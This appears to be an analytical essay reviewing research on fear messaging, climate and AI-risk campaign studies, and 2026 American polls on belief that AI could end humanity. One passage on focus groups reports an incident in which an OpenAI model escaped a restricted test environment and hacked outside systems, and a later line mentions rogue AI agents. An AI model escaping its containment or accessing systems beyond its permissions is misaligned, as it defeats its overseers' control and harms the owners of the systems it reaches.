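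Feinberg and Willer themselves, with two colleagues, later called the original studies underpowered, meaning too small to detect a realistic effect reliably. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) proposed repeating the work with 6,860 people.

All four also took part in a wider test of well-known climate messages. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) ran five replication studies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that three highly cited strategies persuade people. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. These results are a reason to doubt striking claims based on small climate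 experiments, including the claim that dire messages cause denial.

### Sharing a warning and planting a tree

The largest test of a dire message so far, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), had 59,440 participants in 63 countries. It compared 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, including "doom and gloom" messaging about the consequences. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

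The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 percent, more than any other approach. But it reduced the effort they put into a task that paid for real trees. They searched through numbers for particular combinations, and each page they completed paid for one tree, up to eight. The task was deliberately dull so that helping would take effort.

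Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the gloomy message made planting a few trees seem futile, which fits what the extended parallel process model predicts when response efficacy is low. Another possibility is that people ran out of time or patience. The tree task came last in the survey, and the approaches that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest. One of them was not gloomy, as it asked people to write a letter to a child about what they were doing for the planet. When the researchers adjusted for the time each approach took, some still reduced tree planting, so fatigue may not fully explain the result.

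The message also appeared to reduce support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate. This is better evidence of a backfire than the Berkeley experiment because the sample was much larger. It is still uncertain, because the team hadn't asked people what they believed beforehand and had to estimate it with a statistical model.

If something similar happens with AI, a frightening message may spread widely but gain little support from the sceptics it reaches. That is speculative, and the Oxford experiment with fearful and hopeful articles about AI is evidence against it, since even the fearful article raised average support for a regulator. A drop in tree planting also doesn't mean fear would reduce petition signatures, because signing a petition is more like sharing a post than searching through pages of numbers.

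### Seventeen ways to encourage climate advocacy

Planting a tree is an individual act, whereas AI campaigners mostly want people to pressure governments and companies. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of action. The researchers assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 approaches or to a control group that watched a video about tying knots. Participants could then sign a petition, write a letter that the researchers would deliver to their representative, donate money, or promise to take other steps.

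The most consistently effective approach was to tell people that collective action had worked before and that taking part would make them happier and help them form friendships. It increased public advocacy, such as sharing a video or promising to join a march, by 10 percentage points, and political advocacy by 6. In follow-up experiments, the evidence of past success and the promise of good feelings worked better together than either did alone.

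This is encouraging for response efficacy, but the message may have had an unfair advantage. According to Goldwert and Vlasceanu's *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, participants were asked whether sharing a video could help fight climate change, and those who said no saw the word "Wrong!" They got the same kind of question and feedback about donating to activist groups, and read how letters to officials and climate marches help. Minutes later, the researchers invited them to share a video, write a letter, donate and promise to march. Some may have agreed because they had just learned which answer the researchers preferred.

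The approach that paired fear with possible solutions did less well, and an appeal to guilt about American emissions had no effect. Madalina Vlasceanu, a senior author of the study, said in The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) that she had long assumed "you would need to scare people into action", but that this doesn't work for collective action. The newspaper reported that positive messages consistently outperformed negative ones.

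The results don't support such a clean contrast. Another of the most effective approaches described national parks as pure and sacred, showed people polluted air and burning sequoias, and asked how disgusted they felt. This unpleasant message increased donations, including among Republicans. People may respond well to an unpleasant feeling when it concerns something they value and want to protect. None of the 17 approaches was a bare prediction of disaster, so we can't tell from this study how well one would have worked.

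One approach presented climate change as a threat to health and told people that fossil fuels would cause between 4.4 and 7 million deaths from 2010 to 2050. It ended by telling them that they could help, both on their own and with others. Its small effect on financial advocacy was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The message also contained a video, a quiz and pictures, so the effect of the death toll alone is unknown.

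No one knows how long any of these effects last. The researchers contacted participants again two weeks later, but only a quarter replied, too few to detect a lasting change.

### Reminders of death

Some AI campaigners worry about the word "die" itself. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that people build psychological defences against the knowledge that they will die. According to the theory, a reminder of death makes people hold more tightly to their culture's values, because those values give life a meaning that lasts beyond death.

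*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the standard experiment. Some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a distracting task, they rate an essay that either praises or criticises their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will like the patriotic essay more. *Statistical Analysis in Team Science* summarises a well-known 1994 study in which Americans who had imagined their own death did express more pro-American views.

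Even if this is right, a mention of death won't necessarily make people reject a warning. The theory predicts that they will become more attached to what they already value. An engineer who believes in technological progress might defend that belief by dismissing the claim that AI will kill everyone, while someone who already distrusts technology companies might defend her outlook by accepting it.

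The effect itself is also in doubt. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), Klein and colleagues repeated the 1994 study in 21 laboratories with 2,220 people. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers and others worked without it, to test whether that expertise mattered. The effect didn't appear in either group. Klein and colleagues concluded that the original result was a false positive, or that it depends on conditions that nobody yet understands or no longer exist.

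Defenders of the theory, including Tom Pyszczynski, one of the original researchers, replied that the project had broken its own plan by including laboratories with too few participants. When they left those out, they found the effect in the laboratories that had followed the original researchers' advice. The complaint was fair, but the effect should not depend so heavily on which laboratories are included. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports a reanalysis that varied the studies included and the statistical assumptions, and most versions gave evidence against the effect.

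Treger and colleagues also report a set of failed replications, and Sætrevik and Sjåstad, in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, found no effect in a preregistered study. The very large literature supporting the theory may not be strong evidence for it. A 2025 review by Chen and colleagues examined publication bias in more than 800 studies, and a Replication Index blog post, *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), suggests that the review may be "the nail in the coffin". *Are we truly special and unique?* reports another failed replication and suggests, more cautiously, that the effect may be real but much smaller than the early studies indicated, or may appear only in some populations.

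Fear-appeal research gives campaigners a more direct test than essays about patriotism do. Of the 248 studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, 89 used messages that mentioned death. Terror management theory predicts that mentioning death will weaken a message asking people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, and strengthen one recommending something that boosts it. Neither prediction held. Most of the messages concerned one person's death from an illness or accident rather than everyone's, but the results give advocates little reason to avoid the word "death".

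## Which AI messages move people to act

Campaigners who want people to act on AI can talk about jobs, children or data centres instead of death. Two studies, one in the United States and one in Britain, ranked such themes by how likely they are to mobilise people, and human extinction came last in both. Neither study varied the number of deaths, so the results concern extinction as a theme and provide little evidence about the effect of a death toll's size.

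### Choosing the best and worst of four

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The team kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 election. Much of the paper's other evidence comes from the Seismic Foundation, whose research the team describes as its own. The foundation looks for audiences that would respond to messages about AI risk and take political action.

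The team used MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set. Each respondent did this 15 times, seeing four of the 18 messages at random each time. Suppose a woman sees these four, which are invented for illustration:

- AI could take your job.
- Chatbots are harming children.
- AI could help terrorists build a biological weapon.
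- AI could end humanity.

A survey respondent sees four messages and picks the first as the most compelling and the last as the least. Those two answers settle five of the six comparisons between pairs of messages, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. The method also stops people from giving everything a high rating, a common problem when surveys ask about one message at a time.

A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. Each message in this survey appeared about 3,500 times. If people had picked one message as the most compelling 1,400 times and the least compelling 500 times, its score would be:

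(1,400 − 500) / 3,500 ≈ 0.26

A message with those counts reversed would score about −0.26.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. It came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the detailed results are less uniform than the claim in the paper's abstract that it did worst "across all demographics".

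The result for weapons is the most relevant to warnings about mass death. Weapons of mass destruction could also kill enormous numbers of people, yet messages about them scored higher than messages about existential risk, so scale alone probably doesn't explain the extinction messages' lower scores. People may find it easier to picture how a weapon kills, or security worries at the time may have raised the scores for weapons, as Trippenbach and colleagues think.

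### What a ranking leaves out

Every MaxDiff question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if all six are excellent. Suppose 60 percent of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 40 percent after reading about extinction. If 20 percent would sign without any message, the extinction message doubles the number of signatures, but if 50 percent would, it reduces them. Respondents could make the same MaxDiff choices in both cases.

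The survey had no control group, so it could not distinguish between these cases. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore go beyond their data when they conclude that existential risks "fail to mobilize concern or action". In the experiments that had control groups, headlines and articles about AI catastrophe made people see the danger as greater. In the Oxford experiment, even the frightening article raised support for a regulator.

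Respondents also only judged which messages were compelling, without having to act on them. The team took these judgments as a guide to what would make respondents sign a petition or contact a representative, but its focus groups give a reason to doubt this for jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

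Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One mental health message, in which AI had been a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", pulled down its theme's average. Without it, the mental health messages would have averaged zero, meaning people picked them as best and worst about equally often. One clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way, though Trippenbach and colleagues argue that theme mattered more than style. They acknowledge that 18 messages cover only a small part of what campaigners could say.

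### A British trial with a real petition

The second study comes from the Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements. *AI in on the march*, an earlier report from the lab (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), described campaigners as divided between those who address present harms and those who prioritise the risk of extinction. The lab then posted a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund research and charitable projects, which said that almost nobody had studied how to turn concern about AI into action. The lab planned to assign people to read about different harms, such as job losses, surveillance, warfare or extinction, and then measure both what they intended to do and what they did.

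The resulting preregistered trial, in March 2026, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the main results as an index of willingness to act, on which the top harm scored 100 and extinction scored 14. The table shows these results beside the American ranking.

| Theme | American MaxDiff survey | British index |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | not tested | 100 |
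| Jobs | highest | 58 |
| Children | second | not tested separately |
| Damage to relationships | not tested | 38 |
| Human extinction | lowest | 14 |

Messages about extinction did worst in both countries, a result made more convincing by the studies' very different methods. The studies agree less about what works best. Messages about jobs did best in the United States, but in Britain they came well behind messages about environmental harm, which the American survey didn't include. The difference might also reflect the two countries' economies or how each study measured success.

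The top harm's score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, with the most mobilising harm setting the top of the scale. If so, extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act, or that extinction had a seventh of the top harm's effect. For example, if 30 percent of people would act after reading about the environment and 25 percent after reading about extinction, an index that stretches small differences across its whole range could still put the two far apart. A campaigner would need the underlying percentages to know how many fewer people would act on a message about extinction.

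By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence of action than a statement of intent, but the overall figure doesn't show which harms led people to sign. Some would presumably have signed without reading about any harm, particularly in a country where regulation is popular.

The harm that worries people most may not be the one most likely to move them to act. *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), the Contentious Politics of AI Network's newsletter about opposition to AI, reported that the Social Change Lab had found people most concerned about AI-enabled warfare, and inferred that warfare was the most likely to prompt protest. If the newsletter was describing the same trial, the index contradicts that inference, because environmental harm ranked first for willingness to act.

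Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. People were also more willing to act when a harm was already happening and when they were concerned for others, especially people they felt responsible for. These findings would explain why campaigns against data centres do well. A resident whose electricity bill rises has much more reason to be angry about that than about a future superintelligence. She can blame a particular company, already sees the harm, and knows neighbours who are paying too.

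But the researchers assigned the harms, not the anger, so this finding has the same weakness as the Oxford evidence about fear. It is a weak reason for campaigners to try to make people angry, though it suggests that fear is not the only emotion worth studying.

The lab has links to climate activism. Its founder worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, and its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the craigslist Charitable Fund. A sceptic might therefore question why environmental harm ranked first, since preregistration doesn't guarantee that the researchers wrote equally good messages about every harm. The lab also had views about style before the trial. In a 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence, it called for credible people who could describe AI threats "in human terms", and noted that Geoffrey Hinton's worries about the end of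 humanity had quickly dropped out of the news.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* finds the same pattern outside the survey. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026 in the largest protest yet about the risks of AI, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair to the marchers, because signing a petition takes a minute, and a town can refuse a building permit but can't stop superintelligence. The march also didn't test the extinction message alone. About half the marchers came from Pull the Plug, which focuses on existing harms, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a post by the campaign group that helped organise the march.

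### A nearer date and a real event

If people respond more to harms happening now, bringing a forecast closer should worry them more. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a survey experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with job losses. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with each group given a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group received no date.

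When the researchers combined the three groups, reading a forecast made people slightly more worried about losing jobs to technology. People also expected automation somewhat sooner. But those who read about 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than those who read about 2060, and the forecasts barely changed support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a claim of imminent disruption.

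That explanation is plausible but untested, because the study did not examine how credible people found the forecasts. The results also don't show that a distant date works better than a near one. With roughly 600 people in each group, one small effect can reach statistical significance while two others of similar size do not. The safer conclusion is that changing the date made little difference.

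This does not necessarily conflict with the British trial, because the two studies compared different things. A reader told in March 2024 that AI might take her job in 2026 had only a forecast, and little way of checking it, whereas someone who reads about a harm that has already happened has evidence that it is possible. Present harms may move people to act largely because they are easier to believe. If so, changing the date of a predicted catastrophe from 2060 to 2030 would make it nearer but no more credible.

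Focus groups in the summer of 2026 give some support to this idea. The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) doesn't identify who paid for the work. The firm was clearly looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, since it discusses where its own messaging "fell short".

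In the first round, in July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic AI risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped a restricted test environment and hacked outside systems. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

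This evidence is only suggestive. Engagious gives no scores or numbers of participants, and focus groups are usually too small to represent the public. The firm also replaced an unconvincing claim in the script that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have made the second round more persuasive. A better test would randomly assign people to hear the same script with the executives' warnings, the incident or neither.

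The incident could also teach people that an AI system has already got around its restrictions, but it doesn't show that AI is likely to kill everyone. Participants immediately brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so some may have drawn on the films to imagine where the incident could lead. A speaker who wants people to understand the risk would need to explain how such an incident bears on the larger danger and what the evidence doesn't show.

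*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* showed that a story can be compelling without being real, using an imagined victim of a nerve agent. The familiar weapon and single victim may have partly made up for the lack of a real event like the one Engagious used.

In the first round of focus groups, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they were worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government tests of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents, and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general than of these specific measures, and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them competently. If support among the wider public also doesn't depend on worry about catastrophe, campaigners for such measures may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction.

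### Leading with present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues don't dismiss extinction risk, but they argue that politicians will not resist the AI industry until voters care about the subject, and that voters will care only if campaigns start with harms they already recognise. The resulting laws could also reduce the larger dangers. After the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots, for example, lawmakers might require safety tests before release, independent audits, and whistleblower protections. A regulator that can require tests for one danger could later require them for another, such as AI helping people make biological weapons.

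The argument depends on whether laws expand in this way. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner attributed partly to the negative effects of online content. Her father's campaign helped build the political pressure for the Online Safety Act, which covers much more than the kind of material she saw. But one case, picked after it had succeeded, doesn't show how often a narrow cause leads to a broad law. The post itself says its least proven claim is that such laws overlap with the rules advanced AI needs.

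Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the plan could fail if politicians pass age limits for chatbots and consider the problem solved, or if the industry portrays the campaign as a moral panic. They still call mobilising people around everyday harms "necessary", which their evidence can't establish, because a survey that ranks messages doesn't show that the lower-ranked ones could never build a movement.

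Some organisations care about present harms for their own sake. In AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, co-director Sarah Myers West objects to the power companies gain over people's lives as they put AI into everything. For her, campaigning against this is justified whether or not it reduces extinction risk.

### Stating the extinction claim plainly

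People who would rather talk openly about extinction argue that the reason people join a campaign affects which policies they will support. A mother might join because chatbots are harming children. If companies then bar anyone under 18, she has what she wanted, and the campaign has given her no reason to support limits on building more powerful systems. She would have a reason if she believed that superintelligence could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, so for them a popular movement that won only age limits would have failed.

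PauseAI UK reasons similarly. It wants an international agreement to pause development of the most powerful AI until experts can make it safe. *One year of PauseAI UK* admits that there are "large short-term incentives" to water down the message, but warns that this would shift attention away from the most severe risks. The group sees its name as a safeguard, because nobody can join PauseAI without learning what it wants.

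The better message therefore depends partly on which law a campaigner wants to pass. Participants in the Engagious focus groups accepted six policies without being convinced of a catastrophe, but none of those policies was a pause. In the Oxford experiment, the frightening article raised support for a six-month pause the most. This is slim evidence, but it makes sense that people would want a strong reason before supporting a drastic measure.

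Honesty is a separate reason for speakers to state their main concern. A speaker who believes that AI will probably kill everyone, but talks only about jobs because jobs poll better, conceals her main reason for speaking even if every sentence is true. Her listeners can't examine that reason, and if they discover it later, they may wonder what else she left out. They also learn nothing about a danger that many leading scientists take seriously, so a campaign could mobilise them without improving their understanding.

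The usual reply is that starting with a danger people recognise isn't deceptive if the speaker goes on to explain the rest. Engagious recommends starting with current problems, then moving to a real incident, possible catastrophes and finally specific laws. This order answers most of the honesty objection, because listeners hear about catastrophe before anyone asks for their support. But it doesn't help a campaigner who has room for only one sentence on a poster.

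The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. PauseAI UK accepts that job losses and killer robots will motivate more people than extinction, and calls them "a good stepping stone" towards concern about extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts that catastrophic risk matters but objects to opening the message with extinction. They still disagree mostly about whether a movement that begins with jobs or children will ever take up the larger danger.

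Plain speech about extinction also doesn't have to sound hopeless. The summary of FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. The claim that everyone will die *if* anyone builds superintelligence leaves open the possibility that nobody will build it. A speaker can be just as blunt about the danger and then explain how governments could prevent it. The research on fear appeals suggests that this explanation would help.

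Broadening the message brings in people with different aims. The writer Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, expects a mass movement to adopt simplistic slogans and push for "untractable or misguided proposals". Trippenbach and colleagues cite Leicht to support their case against a movement focused narrowly on AI safety, but they propose a broad coalition, which he objects to in Transformer. Cathy Rogers of the Social Change Lab replies in the same article that technical and policy experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. Neither Leicht nor Rogers has tested the question, which would require following a campaign's members over time to see what they learn and which policies they support.

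A message only about extinction can also put off potential supporters. One commenter on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thinks the arguments for extinction risk are wrong and that repeating them helps AI companies with "marketing hype". The commenter would join a movement against harms already visible, but not one concerned solely with extinction. A campaign could recruit this person by starting with present harms, but might lose them when it turned to extinction.

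## Believing that AI could end humanity, and ranking it as a priority

Most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but few put AI among the country's most important issues.

### What Americans believed in 2023

Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023, about a month before the Center for AI Safety published its statement. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9 percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. It also estimated that 72 percent worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. When respondents picked the most likely cause of extinction from a list, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI, fewer than chose pandemics or asteroids.

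People who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry about it. This expectation predicted worry better than the belief that AI could cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that people find losing a job easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and may dwell on it more because they could prepare for it. It also points out that a question about overall harm covers many more concerns than one about extinction.

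A YouGov poll shortly before had produced more alarming results. Forty-four percent of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause human extinction, with no time limit, and 46 percent were concerned that it might. Rethink Priorities asked about worry and likelihood separately because "concerned" is ambiguous. It can mean that someone thinks extinction is probable, thinks it would be terrible, or feels anxious about it.

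### Believing it likely but ranking other issues higher

People in five countries ranked AI low in the Seismic Foundation's survey of June 2025. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, also found that AI ranked low, at 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

These surveys don't show whether the people who fear extinction also prioritize AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll that does, conducted by the magazine The Argument among 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6 percent listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

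That leaves only about 2 percent of voters who did both. The share who ranked AI in their top two was therefore:

Among those who thought extinction likely: 2 / 27 ≈ 7 percent

Among everyone else: 4 / 73 ≈ 5 percent

Rounding makes these figures rough, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to how voters ranked it.

The headline's "don't care" goes too far, because respondents could list only two issues. Someone who worried about rent, her mother's medical bills and AI had to leave one out. She may also think extinction is likely but decades away, or doubt that her vote would affect it. Coleman and colleagues found that most people would put extinction first only if its probability were much higher than they expected.

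Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares the issue to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. The comparison works well for job losses but less well for extinction, since voters could not punish anyone afterwards. A smaller AI disaster might still have the effect he describes.

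### "More than 10 percent" within a decade

On 8 September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives". The next day, a colleague still at the company put the chance that AI could kill everyone at more than 10 percent, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). McGreevy (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* that the estimate covered the next decade.

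Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that the colleague, Evan Hubinger, said current risks are low and the 10 percent applied to a future without proper safeguards. None of the three headlines included that condition. If safeguards are likely, the overall risk could be well below 10 percent. However, Hubinger's words as quoted in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) include no such condition, so the qualification may be looser than Maxwell's summary implies.

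Hubinger's warning combined totality framing with a probability and a deadline, both of which the 2023 statement lacked. It also came from someone helping to build the technology. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. That same month, Bill Gates made his remarks about a billion deaths, so Americans heard several kinds of catastrophe message at once.

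### The polls that followed

Politico published the earliest of the major polls, for which the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk "significant" and 26 percent called it moderate. These groups total 63 percent, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

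Respondents rated a risk, not their own fear, and the largest group among the 63 percent chose "moderate". Landymore (2026) nevertheless reported these results under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They are also optimistic about AI's contribution to science.

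*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026) reported the highest figure. Asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38 percent of respondents said they were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, a total of 73 percent. When asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting by themselves. Many of the 73 percent may therefore have been thinking of misuse rather than the loss of control that worries many AI researchers.

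The polls also covered what AI developers should do next. In the Politico poll, 48 percent said that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31 percent wanted them to continue. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, which offered four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The CBS poll also found more support for slowing than for stopping.

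Support for a pause looks weaker in the Quinnipiac poll mainly because people could choose something milder. When the only choices are pausing and continuing, a person who wants companies to slow down has to choose one of them. Advocates of a pause could accurately quote the 48 percent, and opponents the 30 percent. Support for less drastic measures was much broader, with 86 percent in favour of independent safety standards even if they slow development.

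### How 9 percent and 73 percent can both be right

Changes in public opinion can't explain all the differences between these polls. According to SmarterArticles, 53 percent of Americans told Yahoo News and YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The Argument's figure about eight months later was half that, but fear is unlikely to have halved while attitudes were mostly worsening. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found in March 2026 that 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Because that category includes AI, the figure should be at least as high as the one for AI alone.

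| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI extinction is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI extinction is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| YouGov, 2023 | AI extinction is somewhat or very likely, with no date | 44% |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
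| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

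One person could sound worried in some of her answers to these questions and unworried in others without contradicting herself. Suppose a retired teacher thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century. She is concerned, and she might well call that a moderate risk. But she doesn't think extinction is likely, and she thinks it is very unlikely within ten years. She rarely thinks about it in her daily life, and she votes based on health care.

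Quinnipiac's wording is especially easy to agree with because AI only has to "threaten" survival, and only "potentially", with no deadline. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) takes the 73 percent to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That is fair if a risk is any chance above zero, but many people would also say that an asteroid poses a risk in that sense.

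The answer options also affect the results. When Rethink Priorities let people choose only one likely cause of extinction, 8 percent chose a pandemic. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people choose up to three, and 26 percent included a pandemic. Roser also found that many people choose a neutral option when there is one. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 37 percent chose the middle answer, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

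How a survey describes AI may also affect the results. In early 2023, Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9 percent of respondents expected more good than harm. In a Rethink Priorities survey a few months later, 48 percent did. Monmouth's description could easily have brought hostile robots to mind, but it may not explain the whole gap, because the two surveys also offered different answer choices.

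Polls can also be wrong because of how they recruit respondents. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be very inaccurate. One such poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew found 3 percent when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers, while Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific and weighted the responses to correct for imbalances in the sample.

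Even in a perfect sample, a respondent can say she is "very concerned" without having to give up money, time or another cause. Ranking issues at least makes her choose among them. Rethink Priorities warned that questions on such an unfamiliar subject may produce "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot when asked.

People might also hide their real view to avoid seeming unhinged or naive. Rethink Priorities checked for this by asking respondents to guess what share of Americans believed extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13 percent, slightly above the 9 percent who said they believed it themselves. This could mean that a few people were hiding their fears, or that people are bad at guessing what others think.

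### Whether the warnings changed anyone's mind

SmarterArticles claims that after the September warnings "the belief rose on cue" but behaviour did not change. Its evidence supports neither claim. It compares an earlier figure of 53 percent, who called AI's destruction of humanity likely, with a later figure of 63 percent, who told Politico that the risk was at least moderate. Someone who considered the risk moderate but the outcome unlikely would count only in the second figure, so the difference in wording could explain the rise. For behaviour, the article cites a London protest march in February and a Gallup survey of national worries in March, but both came before the warnings. The Gallup survey also did not include AI among its 16 categories, so respondents could not have chosen it.

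A repeated question is much more informative. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 55 percent before the warnings and 53 percent afterwards. So the warnings did not noticeably worsen people's general view of AI, although someone could become more afraid of extinction and still find a chatbot useful at work.

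YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov repeated the same question, but polls three years apart can't isolate the effect of a week of headlines. The results do suggest that different political groups can react very differently to a message about everyone dying. President Trump has dismissed the warnings, and some conservatives may be following him. Still, 60 percent of his voters saw at least a moderate risk in the Politico poll, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters.

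Suppose a pollster had also asked Quinnipiac's survival question in August, and concern had risen from 63 to 73 percent. That would be good evidence that opinion changed over those weeks, but not that Hubinger's "10 percent" changed it, because the same period brought a resignation, Amodei's essay, Gates's interviews and news about rogue AI agents. Some of the rise might have happened anyway, since concern was already growing before the September warnings. Between 2021 and June 2026, the ratio of concerned to excited Americans in Pew's surveys rose from about two to one to more than five to one. In Australia, Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that the share who saw a risk of extinction within twenty years had risen from 20 to 25 percent since 2023.

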